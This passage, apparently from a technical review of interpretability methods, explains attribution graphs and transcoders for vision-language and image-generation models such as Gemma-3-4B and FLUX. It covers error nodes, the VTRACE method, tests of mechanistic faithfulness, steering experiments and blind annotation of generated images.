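The graphs therefore explain text features much better than image features. Mazur and colleagues recommend treating a graph of an image feature as explaining roughly half of the feature's input. They suggest that image MLPs are harder to imitate because most of the combining of the prompt with the picture happens there.

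Some error nodes in this table contain what the transcoders failed to reconstruct, which only better transcoders could reduce. Others contain features left untraced because the program reached its limit on backward passes, and more computing time could reduce those. The published shares combine the two kinds, so readers can't tell from them which remedy would help more.

Small contributions are also a bigger problem in images. The program drops any contribution below 0.001, but a feature active across hundreds of patches may make many contributions that small. For a typical image feature, the graph before pruning misses about 3 units out of 50.

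The shares understate the problem in one way, because they cover only the arrows that lead directly into the target. The features that supply 46.1 percent have error nodes among their own sources, so researchers can trace less than 46.1 percent back to the prompt or the noise.

The percentages also leave out constants, such as transcoder biases. If a feature has a preactivation of 2 and the constants contribute −8, the other inputs contribute 10, and the percentages are shares of that 10. In FLUX, some of the constants come from the CLIP vector for the whole prompt. These are fixed within a graph but change with the prompt, so two prompts may produce different preactivations for a reason that neither graph shows.

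Error nodes can still hide part of a computation even when attention is explained. Kamath and colleagues traced the choice of option B to the "correct answer" feature, but they could not work out in detail how the model computed that feature, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. Cross-layer transcoders can help, as they did for the prompt about patent examiners, but neither image study used them.

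### Parts of the model outside the graph

The graphs of Gemma-3-4B begin after the vision encoder, so they cannot show why the model missed the sixth finger. Yang and colleagues suspect that the encoder failed, but they acknowledge in their supplement that the language model may not have used the evidence. Both cases could produce the same graph, because tracing works backward from the answer and includes only what contributed to it. Information in an image token that has no effect on the traced logits does not appear.

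The graphs of FLUX.1[schnell] also leave out its 38 single-stream blocks. Mazur and colleagues chose double-stream blocks partly because each MLP in them handles only text tokens or only image tokens, so an arrow from text to image has a clear meaning. All 24 blocks in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium keep text and image separate in this way.

In FLUX, the untraced blocks come after the traced ones. A graph can therefore show what activated the red feature in block 10, but not how that feature made a stop sign red.

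A graph of one denoising step also leaves out what happened in earlier steps. A path in the graph for the fourth step may end at the unfinished picture. If that picture already contains a red sign, the graph cannot show how the first three steps made it red. Joining the four graphs would require tracing all 57 blocks, because each step passes its result to the next only after the last block.

### Repeated features and cancelled contributions

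Yang and colleagues often found many near-duplicate visual features in the same graph, which can happen when each transcoder covers only one layer. Deleting one of them may have little effect because the others still carry the signal.

One suggested remedy is to use cross-layer transcoders, although these can hide steps that actually happen in sequence. Merging similar features by hand is risky too. The two reflection features in FLUX were active in nearly the same places, but one controls reflections more cleanly than the other, and merging them would have hidden that difference.

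Contributions can also cancel when Mazur and colleagues merge a feature's nodes across positions. They limit this problem by tracing the graph before merging, so cancellation cannot prevent the program from finding a feature. But they prune after merging, based on the merged arrows. If a feature adds 3 to the target from some patches and subtracts 2.9 from others, its merged arrow has a weight of only 0.1. Pruning may then remove the feature even though it has a strong effect from both groups of patches.

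They report that cancellation does not seem to be the main limitation in their case studies. Researchers could check this by comparing the size of each merged arrow (0.1 in this example) with the total size of its parts (5.9). A large gap would show which features they need to examine separately at each position.

The maps of where each feature is active recover some of the lost detail. In the maps for the prompt with the red house on the left, the "left" features are active on the whole phrase "red house on the left", including the words for the object. This explains why "left" appears in the graph for red while the location of the blue car does not.

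### From one word to a whole answer

An attribution graph explains one token, so Yang and colleagues needed two graphs for "sea otter". Vision-language models often write several sentences of reasoning before they answer. At 20 minutes per graph, graphing every token of a 500-token response would take about a week on one H100. Someone would then have to work out how the 500 graphs fit together.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, take a different approach with VTRACE, a method that ranks the image patches and the words of the prompt by how much the response depends on them. It first estimates how much each token i contributes directly to each later token j. In one layer, the contribution is

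w(i→j) = max(0, c(i→j) · Δ(j)) / ‖Δ(j)‖

where Δ(j) is the vector that attention adds to token j and c(i→j) is the part that comes from token i. Before this calculation, the program subtracts from c what an average token of the same kind, image or text, would have sent. If attention adds (3, 4) to a token and (1, 0.5) of this comes from a certain patch, the patch's contribution is (3 + 2) / 5 = 1. The program averages the contributions over all layers and collects them in a matrix W.

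Evidence from a picture often reaches the answer through the words of the reasoning, so the program then adds up the paths of every length:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

This is nearly the same sum that Ameisen and colleagues use for pruning, except that the nodes are tokens instead of features and the constant γ sets the weight of longer paths. In one example, the relevant evidence is a police officer's cap. Counting only direct contributions ranks the cap 164th among 176 patches. Following the single strongest path raises it to 51st, and including all paths raises it to 2nd, because the cap also affected words such as "wearing" and "badge" earlier in the reasoning.

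Words in the prompt tend to get higher scores than image patches, so the last step rescales the two groups. The program masks the image, then the text, then both, and measures how much the log-probability of the response falls each time. Suppose it falls by 4 without the image, by 6 without the text and by 12 without either. Their effects overlap, so the program averages what each group contributes alone and what it adds when the other is present. The image gets (4 + 12 − 6) / 2 = 5, and the text gets (6 + 12 − 4) / 2 = 7. Image patches therefore receive 5/12 of the total score.

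Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six sets of visual reasoning questions, mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B. They removed tokens in order of their rank and measured how quickly the original response became less likely. They also tried the reverse, starting with every token removed and restoring them. VTRACE did better than the seven other methods in both tests. Its average score was 18.0 percent lower than the best results from those methods for removal, where lower is better, and 7.1 percent higher for restoration.

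Most of the improvement came from following indirect paths. Without them, the restoration score fell from 0.610 to 0.470, while leaving out the rescaling lowered it only to 0.602. Scoring a whole response took a median of 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for part of one.

VTRACE is this fast because it leaves out much of what an attribution graph contains. It has no nodes for features and does not trace the MLPs. It could show that an answer of "five" depended on the image patches over a hand, but not whether the model counted the fingers or relied on a feature that links hands with the number five. Like attribution graphs, it also takes the attention weights as given, so it does not explain how the model computed them.

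Two of VTRACE's simplifications may distort the ranking. It sets negative contributions to zero, so it cannot show that a patch counted against the answer. It also averages over layers, so its paths ignore layer order. A path might combine information entering a token in layer 30 with information leaving it in layer 5, which cannot happen in the model.

VTRACE would need changes to work on Gemma 3. It counts only contributions from earlier tokens to later ones, but Gemma 3's image tokens exchange information in both directions. Counting both directions would create loops, so the sum over paths would no longer end after a fixed number of steps.

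Researchers could still combine the two methods by using VTRACE to find the few words in a long answer that depend most on the picture, then computing attribution graphs for those words alone.

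## How can one tell whether a graph describes the model's real computation?

A local replacement model matches the original's output by construction, so researchers need other evidence that the two models work the same way. They measure mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the replacement model responds to internal changes as the original does.

A transcoder can be unfaithful even when it reproduces the MLP's output exactly. Suppose an MLP recognizes planets by their round outline, and every planet in the transcoder's training pictures has a black background. The transcoder might learn a planet feature that depends on the background. On a photograph of Mars against a black background, the MLP and the transcoder give the same output, the error node is zero, and the graph has a strong arrow from "black background" to "planet". But if an experimenter deletes the activity that represents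 the outline, the original model stops recognizing a planet while the replacement model still recognizes one.

Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder with a perfect score on its training data could still have learned a different function from the MLP, and so could fail on unfamiliar inputs. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied data and by making the transcoder match every layer instead of only the final output. Neither measure rules it out, so they also test their graphs with experiments.

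### Running the replacement model without corrections

The simplest test is to leave out the error terms and run the transcoders by themselves. If the output changes a lot, the transcoders have missed something that matters.

The figure of about 50 percent next-token agreement comes from a test of this kind on an 18-layer language model. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80 percent confidence, because very predictable tokens would make the test too easy. Their largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. So a fairly small error in each layer changed about half of the predictions. Per-layer transcoders, the type used in both Gemma studies, matched the original model less often.

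Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on FLUX.1[schnell]. For 512 prompts, they replaced all 32 MLPs for which they had transcoders, at all four denoising steps, and compared the final latents with the original ones. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.78. For two latents of equal length, this means their difference is about two thirds as long as either one. The pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

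The researchers conclude that the transcoders are accurate enough for circuit analysis. This is hard to judge from the score alone because they give no reference value. Both runs start from the same noise and prompt, and 41 of the 57 blocks are unchanged, so even poor transcoders might produce a fairly similar picture. Replacing each MLP's output with its average would show how much of the similarity depends on the transcoders.

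They also measured the local replacement model with its corrections in place, which tests only whether the program works. Its similarity to the original was 0.985 when they used it for the first denoising step and 1.000 when they used it for the last. The small difference comes from rounding errors, which later steps amplify.

A good score without corrections is also weak evidence about the mechanism. For example, the transcoder with the black-background feature would score well on every picture of a planet in space.

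### How much of the graph consists of features?

Researchers can also measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and inputs instead of error nodes. In the worked example about Mars, the two error contributions have influence scores of 0.10 and 0.08, so features supply the remaining 82 percent.

Ameisen and colleagues use two such measures. The replacement score counts only paths that don't begin at an error node, and on the prompt about patent examiners it rose from 37 to 61 percent with cross-layer transcoders. Completeness, which gives partial credit for each node, rose only from 78 to 80 percent. A graph can therefore account for most of the input to each node even when most of its paths begin at an error node.

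These scores help identify prompts on which the method fails. When researchers used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Unusual pictures might cause the same problem in an image model if the transcoders' training data included few like them.

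For FLUX, Mazur and colleagues checked whether the recorded arrows into each target added up to the amount they should explain. Before pruning, the average discrepancy was 7.9 percent for image features and 5.1 percent for text features. Pruning raised these averages to 12.4 and 9.1 percent, and in the worst cases the discrepancy was about 30 percent.

A low score on any of these measures means that the graph is incomplete, but even a high score does not mean that its arrows are right, because all the measures describe the local replacement model. For instance, the wrong arrow in the example with the black background would count as fully explained.

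### Comparing the graph's predictions with the original model

A stronger test is to change something in the original model and check whether the effect matches the graph. Ameisen and colleagues did this on 20 prompts, deleting each feature in turn and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence score predicted the size of the change better than its direct arrow to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. Tracing indirect paths therefore provides information about features' effects that a list of the most active features lacks.

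They then tested the connections between features. For each pair, they deleted the earlier feature and measured how much the later one's activation changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores was 0.72. This measure compares rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The graph therefore predicted fairly well which effects would be large. The test used absolute values, so it did not check whether the graph correctly showed which features raise or lower others.

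Part of this agreement is built into the method. M, the Mars feature, exists only in the transcoder, so researchers measure it by applying the transcoder's encoder to the original model's residual stream. They delete V, the red-planet feature, by subtracting its decoder vector from that same stream. With attention held fixed, this must lower M by almost exactly the 2.0 shown on the arrow from V to M, because that number is calculated from V's decoder vector and M's encoder vector.

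At the next step, a real MLP in the original model responds to the missing signal, and it may not respond as M does. Ameisen and colleagues say that in a chain from A to B to C, the effect on B follows automatically, and the effects on C and the output are the informative part of the experiment. They do not report the correlation separately for pairs connected only through other features, where agreement would be better evidence.

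### How quickly does the agreement fade?

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the original model with the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change at one token position in both. At each later layer, they subtracted the activations of the undisturbed run to isolate the effect of the change, then compared the effects in the two models.

Even one layer after the change, the replacement model responded noticeably differently from the original. The effects on the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. For example, if the change moves the original model's activation by (5, 0) and the replacement model's by (4, 3), the cosine is 20 / 25 = 0.8. The squared difference is 1 + 9 = 10, and dividing it by the squared length of the original effect gives 10 / 25 = 0.4.

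The discrepancies then grow from layer to layer. The direction of the effect gradually becomes less accurate, while its size can become completely wrong. The researchers suspect that frozen normalization causes the errors in size. They kept attention fixed in both models, so the comparison does not include errors from frozen attention.

They tried altering an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector, and adding a random direction. They consider the first change the most realistic, because a random direction may have little effect on either model and the replacement model is most sensitive to changes along an encoder vector. For their largest transcoder, the cosine similarity one layer later was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

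Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size, even though they reconstructed activations more accurately and matched more of the original model's predictions. This is some of the clearest evidence that a transcoder can match a model's outputs without matching its mechanisms. Training a larger transcoder until its error is small may therefore not make its graphs more faithful.

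Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest transcoders it accumulated slightly faster over several layers. This matters for Gemma-3-4B, where Damianos and colleagues found paths that span about 32 layers on average, so the two models have many layers in which to diverge after a change near the start of a path. The rate of decay in Gemma might differ from that in the 18-layer model and would need to be measured separately.

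Ameisen and colleagues reconcile these results with their successful case studies partly by noting that the case studies are coarse. In those studies, they usually change a whole supernode and check whether other supernodes and the output go up or down. A graph makes much more precise predictions, about the effect of any feature in any layer on any other. The evidence therefore supports a rough outline of the computation better than the individual numbers on the arrows.

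### The same test in FLUX

Mazur and colleagues compared their graphs with the effects of deleting features in the original FLUX.1[schnell]. In each graph, they chose the 30 features with the most influence on other features. They deleted one feature at one position, reran the denoising step, and measured how the preactivations of the other 29 changed. Repeating this for every feature gives 870 ordered pairs per graph.

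Across 30 target features, the average Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.66 for graphs built with 500 backward passes and 0.69 for graphs built with 1,500. These values are close to the 0.72 for the 18-layer language model, but differences between the tests make a direct comparison unreliable. In FLUX, the rest of the model ran normally after the deletion, so attention could change. This makes the test harder because the graph treats attention as fixed.

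Other choices may have made the test easier. All the deleted features were among the most influential, so the test does not show whether the graph is accurate for weak ones. Pairs in which the affected feature comes before the deleted one agree automatically, because the deletion cannot have an effect in either the graph or the model. Counting these pairs would raise the correlation. The researchers also took the target features from their own case studies and note that these features are not an independent sample, although the rules for choosing pairs within each graph left no room for selection by hand.

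This experiment deletes features, whereas most of the pictures in the case studies come from multiplying features by large negative or positive numbers. It is therefore better evidence of how FLUX normally works than, for example, a red sign that turns white at α = −80.

Mazur and colleagues also report that, of the three generators they studied, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has the least faithful graphs. Results for one model are therefore a poor guide to the quality of another's graphs, even when researchers use the same method.

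### Why successful steering doesn't establish a mechanism

Strong changes like those in the FLUX experiments show that a feature can control the output, not that the model normally uses it that way. The same problem affects experiments on language models, where Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation before the output changed meaningfully. When they activated an inactive feature, they often made it significantly stronger than usual. They suspect that deleting features has too little effect because a few features capture only part of the real mechanism. That may be true, but changes this large can also take the network outside its normal range.

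Researchers can choose how strongly to change a feature's activation, which makes a graph harder to refute. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", one supernode promotes an A as the second letter. Reversing its activation had only a minor effect on the output, but reversing it at five times the strength had a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues explain that this supernode influences the output indirectly and contains a single feature, whereas the supernode for the letter D contains six. This explanation is reasonable, but if researchers can always try a stronger change after a failure, almost any feature with some connection to the output will eventually pass the test.

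They also had to choose where the change ends. A cross-layer feature contributes to many layers, so they fixed the MLP outputs over a range of layers and let the later layers respond. They usually tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. This is a sensible way to test whether an effect exists, but it overstates the typical effect. Choosing the range on some prompts and measuring the effect on others would avoid the problem.

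Different mechanisms can also produce the same experimental result. In the Mars example, deleting V lowers the logit from 6.0 to 2.0. According to the graph, 1.0 of this drop comes directly from V and 3.0 comes through M. Suppose the 3.0 instead passes through an MLP in a different layer of the original model. Deleting V would still lower the logit to 2.0, and the experimenter would take this as confirmation of the graph.

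A more specific experiment could separate the two accounts by testing the signal's route as well as its endpoints. The experimenter deletes V but restores the output that the MLP in M's layer had in the undisturbed run. If the graph is right, only the direct contribution is missing and the logit rises to 5.0. If the signal goes through the other MLP, the logit stays at 2.0.

Steering can also affect the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed that patching a single direction can activate a part of the network that was inactive in both original runs. A feature's decoder vector is also a single direction, so steering a feature could do the same, and one could not tell from the size of the effect on the output.

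### Predictions that could fail

A test is more convincing when a wrong graph would probably fail it. One such test is to predict where a change will have no effect. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features for sport and features for Jordan lie on separate paths to "basketball". Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either group strongly affected the output but affected the other group much less. If the two groups had been steps on a single path, suppressing the earlier one should have strongly affected the later one.

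Arithmetic allows more specific predictions. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the approximate size and computed the last digit from 9 + 9.

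By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Because of this result, the researchers caution against reading too much into the exact numbers. The evidence strongly supports the separation between the two paths, but not the detailed account of what happens after a suppression.

In the image studies, the strongest comparable control comes from Mazur and colleagues, who suppressed two weak reflection features and saw no effect. Damianos and colleagues used unrelated questions, which test whether the method reports large connections where none exist, but not whether the connections it finds in relevant pictures are correct.

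Researchers can also compare the features chosen from a graph with an equal number chosen by another rule. In the colour experiment, Mazur and colleagues fixed the three features from the graph before the comparison and used the competing rules to choose others from the text features in blocks 0 to 7. This kind of test mainly measures usefulness, because a correct graph might offer no better targets for steering than a simple ranking, and a partly wrong one might still point to effective features.

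### Who judges the pictures?

A language model's answer is easy to compare with a prediction, but with a generated image, someone has to decide whether it still contains a bat or whether a reflection has become weaker. A researcher who knows which result the graph predicts may interpret unclear images as matching that prediction.

Mazur and colleagues therefore had annotators label 4,099 pairs of images from ten experiments. The annotators saw the prompt, the original picture and the altered one, and chose from a fixed list of labels without knowing which features had changed. Three people labelled each of the 1,524 pairs in five of the experiments, and the other five experiments had one annotator.

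They measured agreement between the three annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 85 percent of pictures and would agree on 40 percent by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.75. Kappa for pairs of annotators ranged from 0.71 to 0.80 across the five experiments combined, and from 0.60 to 0.86 within individual experiments. The researchers used the label that at least two annotators agreed on, or the first annotator's label for the 53 image pairs without a majority.

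This is good agreement for judgments about pictures, so the main results in these five experiments are unlikely to depend on one person's impressions. The colour and reflection experiments had one annotator each, so agreement between annotators could not be measured.

A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also labelled all ten experiments. In four of the five experiments with three annotators, it agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with one another. In the fifth, the baseball-bat experiment, it matched an individual annotator on 49 percent of the images, while two annotators matched each other on 79 percent. It labelled the reflection as removed or weakened in only 16 of 85 pictures after the better reflection feature was suppressed, while the human annotator did so in 44. Every comparison still went in the same direction with its labels, so the labels affect the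 size of the reported effects more than the order of the conditions.

Blind labelling protects against biased judgments about what a picture shows. It can't protect against a wrong explanation of why the picture changed.

### Does the graph hold for other prompts?

Researchers can explain almost any single example after seeing it, so they need to test the explanation on prompts they did not use to form it. Mazur and colleagues took both groups of baseball-bat features from one graph and applied them unchanged to 16 prompts. A feature that worked only because of a quirk of the first prompt would probably have failed on many of the others. However, the prompts all concerned the same object, so the test covers variations of one case, not pictures in general.

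The reported graphs are also a selected sample. The researchers inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, examining 50 to 100 nodes in each. They say they kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later experiment worked. This reduces the risk of reporting only successes, and they include failures such as negation and square wheels. But they still left out graphs that had no clear interpretation, so the share of graphs that lead to a good explanation is unknown.

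Ameisen and colleagues avoided this problem for their completeness and replacement scores by computing them on 260 random passages from a large text collection. A similar set of random photographs and questions would usefully add to the four cases Yang and colleagues examined closely.

### Would another set of transcoders give the same graph?

Researchers can check a graph by training a second set of transcoders on the same model and building a new graph from them. The new features may not match the old ones, but if both graphs show the same main steps, those steps probably reflect something in the model. If the main steps differ, at least one of the graphs describes a product of the transcoders' training.

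Ameisen and colleagues found that larger transcoders have narrower features. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which "during" is likely.

In a related problem, a general feature fails to respond to cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for US cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. In an image model, a feature for dogs could similarly fail to respond to poodles. A graph for a picture of a poodle would then lack the dog feature, although the original model may represent poodles as dogs.

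Grouping features into supernodes can hide some of these differences. Two transcoders might split "during" into different features, but the graphs would look the same once someone grouped those features. Agreement between the grouped graphs is encouraging only if whoever groups each one's features doesn't know what the other graph contains.

The graph also depends on the type of transcoder. The per-layer and cross-layer graphs for the Copenhagen prompt differed even though the model was the same, so they cannot both fully describe the order of events.

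Gemma-3-4B would be convenient for testing this with images, because two groups have each trained per-layer transcoders for it. Tracing the image of the six-fingered hand with the transcoders from Damianos and colleagues could show whether the features for "five" appear again and whether a feature for six is still missing.

Agreement between entirely different methods is better evidence, since they are less likely to share the same mistakes. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues note that their graphs broadly agree with a study of individual neurons by Nikankin and colleagues, who also found that language models combine several rough rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how models represent numbers and found that they likewise add by combining information about size and remainders. The three accounts divide up the computation differently, but all describe rough calculations that work in parallel.

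### Testing the method where the answer is known

The most direct way to test a tracing method is to use it on a network whose mechanism researchers already know. They could set a small network's weights by hand so that it recognizes a red circle by combining one signal for red with another for roundness. They would then train transcoders on the network without using their knowledge of its design, and compare the resulting graph with that design. An arrow from an unrelated signal, or a missing arrow from roundness, would be a definite error.

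Shi and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, used both artificial circuits and circuits discovered in trained transformers to ask whether a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on that circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. A method that works perfectly on an artificial network could still fail on a large trained model, whose mechanisms may be messier. Failure on an artificial network would be more informative, since a method that gets a simple network wrong is unlikely to do better on a complicated one.

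Another approach, causal scrubbing, tests a hypothesis by replacing activations that should be irrelevant if the hypothesis is true. If a model identifies Mars only by its colour and shape, replacing the background activations with those from other photographs should not change the answer. If the answer changes, the hypothesis is incomplete. But the result depends on how researchers make the replacements. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that measures of a circuit's faithfulness can be very sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method.

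Simple tasks can partly substitute for a known circuit. Two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible problems, so Ameisen and colleagues could record which of them activated each feature. This revealed many mistakes in the names they had given features after reading ordinary examples. For instance, they had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

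They expect such mistakes to be more common for vaguer concepts. The same should be true of pictures, since nobody can list every photograph of an otter. But drawings with a limited number of shapes, colours and positions would allow a complete check, at least for features that respond to these properties.

### The image studies compared

The table summarizes what each image study contributes to these tests. A dash means that the study does not appear to report one.

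| Test | Yang and colleagues (Gemma) | Damianos and colleagues (Gemma) | Mazur and colleagues (FLUX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the transcoders | error measured for each layer | 4.9% of variance unexplained on average | whole-picture similarity of 0.78 without corrections |
| Share of the target explained by features | – | – | 46% for image features, 84% for text features |
| Changes in the original model compared with the graph | changed features only in the replacement model | removed parts of pictures, not features | correlation of 0.66 to 0.69 on 30 targets |
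| Controls that should have no effect | – | unrelated questions, shown as examples | two weak reflection features, 85 pictures unchanged |
| Rival selections of equal size | – | patches chosen with SAEs, shown as examples | three other rules for choosing colour features |
| Judging the results | researchers read the outputs | GPT-5 labelled answers as hallucinated or correct | blind labels in ten experiments, κ of 0.71 to 0.80 in five |
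| Range of prompts | a few pictures, no success rate | 150 answers for the hallucination measures | 8 to 17 prompts in each blind experiment |
| Graphs compared across separately trained transcoders | – | – | – |
| Model with a known circuit | – | – | – |
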